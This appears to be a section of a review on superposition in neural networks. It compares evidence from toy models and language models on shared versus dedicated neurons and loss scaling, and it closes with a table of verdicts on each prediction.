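Bricken and colleagues gave up on building a model without superposition because features still shared neurons even after they had eliminated superposition. They had expected that they could build such a model if they accepted a much higher loss. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, a 2024 review by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, incorrectly says they concluded that the loss would make the model infeasible.

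Jermyn and colleagues found that their toy networks could have many or few dedicated neurons at the same loss. Later experiments on more realistic tasks suggested that this result was specific to the original task. Dedicated neurons may therefore increase the loss in language models, even though they did not in that toy model.

Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition to improve small models. They point to nGPT, a transformer that keeps its hidden vectors and the rows of its weight matrices at length 1 and trains faster than a standard one. This constraint resembles their reversed weight decay, but it could also speed up training in other ways. Measuring how much reducing superposition hurts performance would require varying superposition in otherwise similar language models and checking that it had changed.

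### Why toy results may not transfer

We can calculate how sparse the features are and how many share each dimension in a toy model, but in a language model both depend on what we count as a feature. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 text with a dictionary of 512 features and three with a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three responded to letters in base64, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They suggest that there may be no single correct number of features.

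**Related features.** In toy models, features with independent values spread out, which reduces interference. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, features formed clusters with similar directions. This may be partly because some features tend to be active together, but the researchers suspect that similar effects on the output matter more. For example, the features for letters and digits in base64 predict almost the same next tokens. A storage model can't reproduce this effect, because each feature has its own output and confusing any two counts as an error. In a language model, confusing two features does little harm if they lead to the same prediction.

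The storage model's hidden layer resembles the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. We can use its results to estimate how many features the stream might hold, but not to determine whether MLP neurons are dedicated to single features. The activation function affects the stream only through the neurons that read from it and write to it.

In a toy model, features with orthogonal directions don't affect each other's readouts, but with layer normalisation they do. Suppose layer normalisation rescales every vector to length 10, and a ReLU neuron reads one feature with a bias of −6. If that feature is active alone, the neuron receives 10 − 6 = 4 and fires. If three other orthogonal features are equally active, each feature contributes only 5 to its own readout, so the neuron receives 5 − 6 = −1 and doesn't fire. How strong a feature must be to overcome the bias therefore depends on what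 else is active.

A toy model has to produce the right output within one or two layers. In a transformer, a later layer can correct an error or use context to determine which feature activated a shared neuron, so interference that would hurt a toy model's performance may do little harm. A large model can also spread one computation over several layers, so studying one layer may give a misleading picture of how the model represents a feature.

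Toy models usually minimise squared error on the features. A language model minimises cross-entropy on the next token, so an error in a feature matters only if it changes the prediction. This difference strongly affects whether sparse activity leads to dedicated neurons, but it may have little effect on how loss scales with width if the approximation of Liu and colleagues is right.

### Verdicts on the predictions

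| Prediction | Evidence from toy models | Evidence from language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features are stored in superposition | ReLU storage models represent more features than dimensions when features are sparse | Shared neurons for compound words in Pythia; features spread over many neurons in one-layer models; overlapping token directions in four model families | Holds, though nobody can count the features reliably |
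| With strong superposition, loss falls roughly as 1/width | Exponents of 0.89 to 1.01 for three frequency distributions | Exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, but depth also changed with width | The trend fits, but the cause is unproven |
| Important features get dedicated neurons | Important features are the last to share in both storage and computation models | Apparently dedicated neurons for languages and types of text; only about 4% of features matched one neuron in a GELU model | Holds for some features |
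| A softer zero region reduces sharing | Less sharing with GELU and SiLU readouts at high sparsity, mostly in small or informal studies | Extensive sharing in GELU models, with large differences between layers that use the same function | Unresolved; GELU clearly doesn't prevent sharing |
| Forcing sparse activity yields dedicated neurons | Penalties on activity often produce dedicated neurons under squared error | Neurons remained shared even when only one could fire | Fails as a general rule under cross-entropy |
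| Reducing superposition costs performance | Higher loss at the same width when weight decay reduces superposition | SoLU alone reduced performance, but it changed more than superposition | Plausible, but the size of the cost is unknown |
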